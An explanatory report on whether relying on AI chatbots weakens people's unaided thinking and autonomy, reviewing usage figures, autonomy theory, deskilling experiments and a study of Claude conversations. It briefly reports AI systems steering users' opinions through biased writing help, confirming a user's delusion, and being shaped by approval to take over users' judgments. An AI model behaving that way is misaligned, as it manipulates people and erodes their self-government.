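# How far human dependence on AI for thinking can be limited, and at what cost

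## What does it mean to depend on AI for thinking, and what is put at risk?

A person depends on AI for thinking when they cannot, or will not, do a mental task acceptably without an AI system. The task may be recalling a fact, working through an argument, writing a letter or choosing between two treatments. The systems are mostly chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer requests in ordinary language. Others are specialised programs that advise doctors, auditors and other professionals. Many people fear that those who rely on such systems will become worse at thinking on their own and lose some control over their beliefs and choices. But people have always relied on tools and on each other, and have mostly benefited from it.

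The number of users is large and still growing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts the gain over a year at 350 million. The two totals should not be added, because many people use both and a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses.

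In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or code on request, according to estimates in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The share rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), with 33.0% in the United States, 28.8% across the Global North and 16.2% across the Global South. Roughly 5.3 billion people are of working age, so 18.8% is about a billion people, fewer than the weekly users OpenAI alone counts. Part of the gap probably comes from users outside the 15 to 64 age range and from people with more than one account. Part may come from Microsoft's method, which scales up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population and has thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China,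 according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). These figures suggest that somewhat more than a billion people use AI regularly and that most adults still do not.

None of these figures measures dependence. Google reports, for instance, that 38% of school requests to Gemini include an attachment. A usage count like this doesn't distinguish a student who uploads a worksheet for Gemini to fill in from one who uploads their own essay for criticism.

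### Use and dependence

Psychologists call handing a mental task to something outside one's head "cognitive offloading". Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes what a task requires of the mind, so that the task takes less mental work. Their examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, a review of research on memory, gives the example of a shopping list. By this definition, nearly everyone offloads throughout the day. AI can take over more of a task than the older aids can. A reminder stores one intention and a calculator does the arithmetic, while a chatbot can gather the considerations, weigh them and word the conclusion.

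We can tell whether someone depends on a tool, rather than just using it, only when the tool is gone. Suppose a surgeon has offered a woman's mother a risky heart operation, and the mother has asked her two children what they think. The woman is against it, her brother is in favour, and she has to write to him about it.

With light use, she works out her view, writes the letter, and then asks a chatbot whether the tone is too harsh and whether she has misunderstood a medical term. With heavy use, she pastes in the surgeon's notes, asks for the arguments on both sides, asks for a letter, changes a paragraph and sends it. Suppose she handles most difficult letters the second way, and one evening the service is down. The letter takes her three hours instead of twenty minutes and is clumsier, but she is not dependent on the chatbot, despite her heavy use, because she can still tell her brother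 what she thinks and why.

Now suppose that on the same evening she cannot explain her objection to the operation and remembers only that the draft had one. Or suppose she could explain it, but decides that anything she writes will be worse than the chatbot's version, so she waits for the service to come back. She depends on the chatbot in both cases, but in the first she is unable to do the task without it and in the second she is unwilling. When the service is working, her brother could not tell the difference, because the letters he receives might be word for word the same.

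The removal test needs a standard for acceptable work, and that standard is lower for a letter to a brother than for a patient's diagnosis. A drop in quality when AI is taken away therefore doesn't prove dependence, because the work may still be good enough. The test also can't show why someone does a task poorly without AI. A person who writes poor letters unaided may once have written good ones and lost the skill through lack of practice, which is deskilling. She may have used AI since school and never learned, which is never-skilling. Or she may always have been bad at letters, in which case AI makes up for a weakness it didn't cause. Anyone who wants to blame AI therefore also has to know what she could do before she used it, or what she would have learned without it.

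For an organisation, the same question is whether it has people who can still do the work when AI fails or is unavailable.

### What it means to govern oneself

The deeper worry concerns personal autonomy, or people's self-government. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli traces the idea from the Greek city-state, which was autonomous when it made its own laws, to Kant, who held that each individual's reason makes the law, and to Mill, who wanted a private sphere that neither state nor society could enter. Later critics, including the psychologist Carol Gilligan, objected that this picture of a person reasoning independently left out care and relationships, which also make people who they are.

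Cavalli sides with the critics. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis called freedom from all outside influence "a philosophical fantasy", and Cavalli proposes to treat autonomy as a process and a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 (complete determination) to 1 (self-determination), varying with the person and the situation. This seems right, and it rebuts the argument that AI must reduce autonomy simply because it influences people, since parents, newspapers and friends do too. But we can't tell from the scale alone which influences reduce a person's autonomy.

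Epistemic autonomy means governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons. It allows for trust, so long as the person has reasons for it. Deference means believing something because a source one judges to know better says so. The woman defers when she accepts the surgeon's estimate of the risk because surgeons know such things, and she may still be governing her own beliefs. Whether deference to a chatbot works the same way is a separate question. Agency is the ability to act effectively on one's aims. A person can have one without the other. A persuasive letter from a chatbot may win the woman's brother over, which serves her agency, even if she could not defend any of its arguments.

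*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives the most usable account of what is at risk for people who make decisions with AI. It focuses on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within one area of skill or expertise, such as diagnosing patients or auditing accounts, rather than "global" autonomy, the overall level a person has across life. A radiologist, for example, could lose autonomy at work and keep it everywhere else.

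On their account it has two components. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments within the domain. It includes metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which lets a person sense that something is off and deserves a second look. Authentic value-formation is the capacity to form values and preferences in the domain that are really one's own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, and Buijsman and colleagues set only a minimum condition, that the person be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise she cannot ask whether she approves of it.

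They do not conclude that every loss is bad. A coder who works for years with an AI assistant may lose some ability to write code alone, and that may be no problem if the two together produce better code than the coder did alone. They argue that in many cases technology reduces people's autonomy in one task but increases it in the pursuit of higher aims. They regard losses in decision-making and in control over one's values as much more serious than losses in coding or mental arithmetic.

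The argument is good, but the exchange works only if the assistant remains available and the coder can tell good code from bad. Buijsman and colleagues accept the second condition when they say that people should keep learning to code, because it gives them the insight to judge programs and find faults. It is also hard to separate the lower task from the higher aim. If the woman gives up the wording as the lower task and keeps the decision about her mother as the higher one, she may still give up some of the weighing behind that decision, because the draft comes with reasons in it.

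### Four autonomy risks

An autonomy risk is a way that relying on AI may make people less self-governing. Four such risks recur, each with a different mechanism.

People need practice to keep a skill, and they miss that practice when they hand tasks to AI. Those who had the skill slowly lose it, and those who begin with AI may never build it. Buijsman and colleagues cite finance professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and less about how to work unaided, as they relied more on AI. They also cite students who gave good feedback on classmates' work with AI prompts but worse feedback once the prompts were removed. Neither finding proves much alone, because the first is self-reported and, as Buijsman and colleagues concede, the student study did not look at long-term effects.

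People also lose the will to try, and they can lose it faster than the skill. Risko and Gilbert found that people offload thinking partly according to how able they think they are, and that this judgment can be wrong, according to the highlights of their article in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. It is plausible to infer from this that a person who underrates herself hands over more, so she gets fewer chances to find out that she would have managed, and her opinion of herself stays low or sinks. This fits what Buijsman and colleagues call metacognitive deskilling. They report that doctors had less confidence in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems.

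AI can also steer people's beliefs and values, even if nobody intends it to. An AI system's outputs lean one way or another, and people read them when they are unsure and open to suggestion, so repeated small pushes change what they think without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote posts on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against. Those with the assistant were more likely to argue in the direction of its bias, and to hold that view when the researchers asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their own view, and only 30% when it went against it.

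In another experiment they cite, by Vicente and Matute (2023), people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making more errors after the researchers took it away. The experiment tested them on only one unaided task, straight after the assisted one. Buijsman and colleagues predict from this evidence that such shifts accumulate over years. They expect the danger to be greatest for people outside the West, because the leading chatbots tend to reflect American norms.

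Feeling that one has made up one's own mind offers little protection. Cavalli recounts a Lund University experiment in which people picked the face they found most attractive and the experimenters handed them a different one. Most did not notice and explained a choice they had never made.

The last risk is that people lose the ability to check the tool or stop using it. To check an output, they need some sign when it is wrong, and AI systems mostly give none. Buijsman and colleagues contrast this with an MRI scanner, whose known failures radiologists learn to recognise. If a patient breathes at the wrong moment, the radiologist sees it and pauses the scan. Buijsman and colleagues also say that the decline of mental arithmetic has done little harm because calculators are far more reliable than AI and their serious errors are easier to spot.

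Outside pressure can prevent people from ceasing to rely on AI even when their own judgment is intact. NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted, screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. A doctor may know that the painkillers were for a dog, but doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licence or face prosecution.

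The risks make each other worse, most obviously when a person without a skill tries to check work that requires it. Taking the AI away will reveal a lost skill or a lost will to try, but not steering. The woman might write her brother an excellent letter without help, defending an opinion that a chatbot gave her a year ago. Buijsman and colleagues think this kind of loss is also the hardest to repair. Competence may sometimes return simply because the AI is gone, whereas a person whose values have shifted has to work out which of them were originally hers.

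### The range of options

The possible responses range from using AI for everything to using it for nothing. Most fall in between and are forms of selective abstention, which means going without AI for chosen tasks, times, people or stages of work and using it otherwise. For the woman with the letter, the range looks like this.

| Option | What she does |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted use | Uses AI for any part of any task whenever it is convenient |
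| Use that keeps her thinking | Asks the chatbot for questions and objections, and answers them herself |
| Selective abstention by task | Uses AI for tax forms and travel plans, never for family letters |
| Selective abstention by time | Does without it one week in every month |
| Selective abstention by person | Uses it herself, but keeps it from her son while he learns to write |
| Selective abstention by stage of work | Makes up her mind about the operation first, then asks for help with the wording |
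| Total abstention | Uses no AI for any mental task |

Several of these have precedents. Children learn arithmetic without calculators and use them later, which is abstention by person. Pilots, doctors and financial controllers have to refresh their skills every year, and Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people who use AI could similarly do the task alone at regular intervals, or that the system could be temporarily suspended. They knew of no empirical results on whether such training makes up for the missing warning signs. They cite a method of text analysis as an example of abstention by stage. Researchers choose which steps to automate, leave the slow work of classification to a language model and do the evaluation themselves.

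The order of the table is only a rough guide to how much thinking a person gives up. Someone who uses AI every day but questions its answers might keep more of her judgment than someone who only follows its advice on her two most important decisions each year. The options also differ in who can choose them. The woman can adopt any of these rules for herself, but not for her brother, and a rule for a whole profession or country needs some authority to make and enforce it.

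Even if she never uses AI herself, she may still rely on it through the people and institutions that do. The surgeon may have taken the risk estimate from an AI program, and her brother may answer her handwritten letter with one that a chatbot drafted. She has no way to stop this indirect dependence.

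## Does relying on AI weaken people's unaided thinking?

Relying on AI often weakens people's unaided thinking in the short run when the AI supplies answers they would otherwise have worked out themselves. Several studies found no loss when people used AI to explain things, and a few found a gain. The evidence about months or years of use is thinner, and some of it conflicts.

The best studies use a version of the removal test. Researchers give AI to a randomly chosen group, take it away, and then set the same task for everyone, including people who never had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be weaker at the task or less interested in it.

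### Losses after a short session

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, each person got 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a participant could get an answer just by typing "answer?" The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone.

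Participants could skip any problem and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table gives the average shares of the final three problems that participants solved and skipped.

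| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fractions (305 people analysed) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions (585 people analysed) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3. Reading (168 people analysed) | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people with the AI could pass this filter by copying its answers. The filter and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore kept many weak participants who would have been removed from the other group.

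In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on three easy fractions before anyone had AI, and used that test as the filter. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost AI. This time each group lost roughly 12% of its people. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap in skipping was not significant (p = 0.239).

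The 6-point figure is the reliable one for fractions. The more alarming claim, that people stop trying, has weaker support because it rests on the flawed first experiment and on the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

It is also unclear whether these people lost anything. The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many in the AI group had practised on few or none. The gap may therefore exist because the control group improved rather than because the AI group got worse, and a little practice could close it. Participants were also paid the same few dollars however well they did, so little was at stake. Someone who skips a fraction problem under those conditions might persist with a problem at work.

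Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. Someone who gets answers in seconds may come to find ordinary effort slow, and someone who rarely works alone doesn't find out what they can do. Both are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Most (61%) said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Once the AI was gone, those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. The drop seems to be limited to the people who had asked for answers.

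But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the loss. In the same data, people who had the AI but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Neither group used AI at any stage, so it can't explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that a test of three easy fractions didn't detect. Similar differences could account for part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

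Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a larger loss among programmers in a randomised trial, described in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. The 52 participants, mostly junior, regularly used the programming language Python but didn't know Trio, a Python package for writing programs that do several things at once. They used Trio to build two small features, some with an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and then took a quiz on what they had just done.

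The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so on average they learned a good deal less and saved little or no time. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin guess that people without AI made more errors and learned from fixing them.

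This is a case of never-skilling, because nobody in the trial knew Trio beforehand. With about 26 people per group, the true gap could be much smaller than 17 points, or larger. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so nobody knows how the groups would have compared after a month of working with Trio.

Here too, results varied with how people used the AI. Twelve participants relied on it to write or fix their code, and they averaged under 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it to explain things, and their groups averaged 65% or more, about as well as people with no AI. Seven of these asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, and they were faster than everyone except those who had the AI do the whole job. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from screen recordings, and some had only two or three people, so the pattern is tentative.

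Two other studies found a similar effect, and also found that people misjudge it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with discs, some with advice from an AI. The AI helped while it was there but made no reliable difference in later rounds without it. Among the AI users, only those who often reasoned aloud to the AI did better alone than the control group, who had never had it. Those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it. After playing alone, the AI users as a whole still rated their success higher than the control group did.

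The other study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), gave people logic puzzles and let them choose whether to ask AI for help. Those who asked later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. This gap is weak evidence that AI help reduced their skill, because weaker solvers may have asked for more help. A more telling result is that people who used AI consistently did worse alone than their assisted scores implied, while people who worked without it did slightly better later than their earlier scores implied. A teacher or employer who sees only assisted work will tend to overrate the person who did it.

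### Experiments in which people gained

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students learn. In the experiment, 211 Middlebury College students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. One group could use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of that group did, nearly always ChatGPT. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

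On the first test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and those with access to it scored 6.7 points higher. A week later, those without AI averaged 49.5%, and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. The AI group's second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, though the graders' overall rating didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI access were 12.6 points more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain about a third of the gain. A bigger limitation is that students in both groups studied for almost all of their 35 minutes, because they had little else to do in the laboratory. At home, many students use AI to finish sooner, and Contractor and Reyes caution that their results don't imply that widespread use will raise learning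 overall. The overall effect depends on what students do with the time they save.

They also split the AI users by what they had asked for. Students who had ChatGPT do the writing produced much better essays on the day, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students who had it explain things gained little on the day and seemed to do somewhat better later, though the later estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two groups with confidence. Even the students who had ChatGPT write for them did no worse than the control group a week later, which is evidence against the idea that any use of AI for answers leaves people worse off.

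The most likely reason the Middlebury students gained while the fraction solvers lost is that the AI took over different work. People learn to do fractions by doing them, and the AI did them instead. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, which a student can learn by reading a good explanation. Students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, so the AI freed time for the activity that helped on the tests. On this view, people lose most when AI does what they will later have to do alone. That would also explain why Shen and Tamkin's programmers did worst at debugging.

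The Middlebury result is not unusual. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning, and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. One estimate was a loss of 0.19 standard deviations, from Bastani's school trial, where pupils could get full solutions. Many of the gains came from AI that acted as a coach or that pupils used under a teacher's guidance, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of using an ordinary chatbot to do homework.

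Law students have also done better unaided work after using AI. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students in which one group used AI to pull together legal sources. That group did better when everyone then had to analyse a client's problem without AI. The researchers take this as a sign of stronger independent reasoning. The tasks built on each other, though, so these students may simply have started the second one with a better summary of the law. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that they would reason better about a new case.

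A trial with working patent lawyers comes closer to answering the question because it lasted three months. It covered 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, and those who had used AI did better on average in a later test without it, according to the newsletter The Signal. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that senior lawyers gained, while junior lawyers showed no average gain and produced more good work and more poor work than the juniors in the control group. The researchers who ran the trial think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

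Yao also describes call-centre workers who used an AI assistant that suggested replies. When the assistant went down, they still handled chats faster than before they had it. They may have learned good answers from the suggestions, or just had more experience by then.

### Doctors and accountants with a skill to lose

Most of these experiments tested people who were learning something. The best-known evidence that AI makes people lose a skill they already had comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors in the study had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their hospitals introduced an AI system that marks likely adenomas on the screen, and the doctors had it on some days and not on others.

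*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that experienced specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. That is a fall of about a fifth, and a missed adenoma can be fatal.

But this was an observational study that did not assign patients to the two periods at random. If the later patients were healthier or the doctors were busier, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the result a signal that needs testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison. The same review cites a randomised trial in which a similar system raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was running. A hospital could therefore lose some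 unaided skill and still find more adenomas, as long as the AI was nearly always on.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

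The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the system much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

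The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Other evidence also suggests no loss, though it isn't strong. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held up after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later had better results than those who learned without it, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that the loss of skill still needs confirmation,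 which seems a fair summary of the colonoscopy evidence.

In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a clearer case of dependence, though not on AI. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. This was the removal test under real conditions, with work that mattered to them.

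However, the study covered only one group of accountants and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how common such forgetting is. The accountants may not have lost the skills for good, since people often relearn something faster than they first learned it. But the study does show that a workplace can lose the ability to work without its system and not notice. While the system ran, the work got done, and nobody had any reason to check who could still do it by hand.

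### How often people hand over their judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people let AI decide how they should live, a question that tests of fractions, code and polyps barely address. The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The team had an AI model rate each conversation for the risk that a user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values.

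Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was a severe risk of false beliefs, for instance when the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion. Such a risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations involved a user who systematically left moral judgment to the chatbot, or left it many decisions across different parts of life.

Milder cases were much more common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the rate was below 1%. In a moderate case, a user might keep asking "what should I do", or ask the chatbot whether they are a good person. In some of the worst cases, users had Claude write their romantic messages, choose the emojis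 and decide how many hours to wait before sending, across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and they seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. The woman who lets a chatbot write to her brother about their mother's operation is doing the same thing on a smaller scale.

These are ratings of risk, and the researchers usually couldn't see what people went on to do. They found signs of actual harm much less often. In 0.018% of conversations, the user had apparently acted against their own values, and some expressed regret with phrases like "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice.

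The figures could mislead in other ways. They measure the share of conversations affected, but the share of people affected at some point could be much higher, because someone who talks to Claude every day has hundreds of chances a year to hand over a decision. The AI ratings were within one step of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale, a one-step error can mean confusing moderate with severe. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and people may use others differently.

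In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe risk a thumbs-up more often than average. People seem to like having judgments made for them, at least at the time, so a company that trains its chatbot on user approval may unintentionally encourage this.

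### How long the loss lasts and how far it spreads

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and they acknowledge that the effect might disappear within hours. A few studies have waited longer. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a later test than those who had studied without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the trial had 120 participants and that the gap was 11 points after 45 days. This conflicts with the gain that Middlebury students kept for a week, and the difference in delay probably doesn't fully explain why. How the students used the AI and how long they studied may matter more.

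The longest studies come from schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that using AI raised their homework scores but lowered their scores in closed-book exams, including later entrance exams. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses fell mainly on students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that they had AI do it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a commercial maths platform, where students spent less time on problems and learned less from them over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Neither study assigned AI at random, so other changes in students' lives could explain part of the results. Still, both match the experiments on who loses, and they make lasting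 losses fairly likely for students who outsource their schoolwork.

The evidence on adults who practise a skill for years is mixed. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. Users who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. Among the newer of these elite users, those whose practice showed a larger increase in these signs tended to do better in the contests. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise more rather than less. That is plausible, but programmers who were improving without AI would show some of the same signs.

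Chess offers a longer precedent. Yao cites research finding that players who trained with chess computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, even though the computers could beat them. A chess computer replaces the opponent, and the player still has to find the moves.

One widely discussed study adds little here. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), and found less activity in those using ChatGPT. The Anthropic trial was just as small, but it tested what people knew afterwards. Lower brain activity during a task mostly shows that the task took less effort. Only 18 of the 54 people came back for the session in which the researchers swapped the conditions, too few to settle whether the ChatGPT users had become worse at writing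 alone.

Gerlich (2025) surveyed people and found that heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Liu and colleagues class this evidence as correlational, and it doesn't show that AI use caused the lower scores. People who dislike hard thinking have more reason to hand it to AI, and age or education could influence both AI use and critical thinking. The survey results would look much the same whether AI caused a general decline in thinking or had no effect.

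Experiments have shown that people who get answers from AI often do worse, minutes later, at the same kind of task, and school data make it likely that this harms some students over years. We don't yet know whether AI makes people worse at thinking in general, because nearly every study tested people on the kind of work the AI had just done for them. We can't tell from someone's decline at fractions whether they have also become worse at judging an argument or choosing a treatment. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to use AI or go without it for years and then test them on unrelated problems, and it would be hard to find many people willing to go without it.

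## How much can one person think through alone?

One person can think through only a small part of what they believe and decide, and this was true long before AI. Everyone leaves the rest to other people, institutions or tools. These limits don't show that people need AI in particular, though some writers argue that life is becoming too complicated to manage without it.

### How much a mind can hold

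In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) traces the figure to three kinds of task. People could sort single tones or lines into about seven categories, repeat a list of about seven words or digits, and tell at a glance how many objects they were shown, up to about seven. For lists, Miller counted "chunks", units that already make sense to the person. FBICIAUSA is nine letters, but three chunks to someone who recognises the FBI, the CIA and the USA.

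The common estimate that short-term memory holds seven items is probably too high. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that kept people from grouping items into larger chunks, and put the limit at three to five chunks, averaging about four. Researchers still dispute the exact number. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, some think the mind has no fixed number of slots and spreads a limited resource more thinly as items are added. The count also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives about eight for digits, six for concrete words, and one or two for shaded cubes.

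This limit matters less for everyday thinking than it might seem. The woman whose mother may have a heart operation can't keep the surgical risk, the risk of waiting, the recovery time, the cost, her mother's wishes and her brother's view in mind all at once, but she can write them down and compare two at a time. *Regulating Memory Use* points out that most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which the experimenter decides how much people must remember, while in most everyday activities people can decide that for themselves.

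Learning also makes chunks bigger. A cardiologist may see one familiar pattern where the daughter sees ten separate facts. But learning such patterns takes years, so people who want to judge things unaided can get around the limits of memory only where they have time to learn.

### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, built a theory of choice on limits like these. Economists often modelled a person as someone who knows every option, foresees the results of each and picks the best. Simon objected that nobody can do this. He proposed that people have "bounded rationality", meaning that they reason as well as they can with limited information, time and mental power.

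As choices multiply, one person soon can't compare every possible combination. Someone who faces twenty yes-or-no choices that affect one another has just over a million combinations to compare, which would take about two years at one minute each, without sleep.

Simon's alternative was "satisficing", which means setting a standard for what is good enough and taking the first option that meets it. A person looking for a flat might set a maximum rent and commute and take the first place within both limits. If nothing turns up in a month, they relax the standard. They may miss a better flat one street away, but they could only find that out by searching longer, and they can't know beforehand whether the extra search would be worthwhile. Working out the ideal length of the search would itself take time and thought.

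### An hour a day of checking

Suppose the woman decides to take less on other people's word and spends an hour a day checking claims, each of which takes two hours. If the surgeon says that three in a hundred patients die, she has to find a study, read it, and see whether its patients were similar to her mother. At that rate, she can check about 180 claims a year.

Someone who spends an hour a day checking claims, at two hours per claim, can check about 180 a year. She also trusts without checking that the dose on the painkiller packet is safe, that the bridge on her way to work will hold, and that her payslip is right, and she accepts much of what she hears on the news. Any count of such claims is a guess, but 30 a day would make about 11,000 a year, of which she could check fewer than 2%. Checking them all would take 60 hours a day. Even if she accepted only three a day, she could check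 just one in six.

Her real position is worse, because each check rests on further claims she doesn't check. When she reads the study, she assumes the researchers counted the deaths honestly and the statistical method was sound. She can cover more in the same hours by checking sources instead of individual claims. If she satisfies herself that a medical website is reliable, she has some reason to believe everything she later reads there. This is a sensible way to delegate, but she is still relying on other people's thinking.

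### When checking is cheaper than finding

The two-hour figure is an average of very different cases. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 is tedious, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, uses the term "litmus test" for a sign of success that a non-expert can recognise. For example, anyone can test whether someone is an expert axe-thrower by asking them to hit a target. Where a quick test like this exists, people can let a stranger or a chatbot find the answer at little risk, because they will notice if it is wrong.

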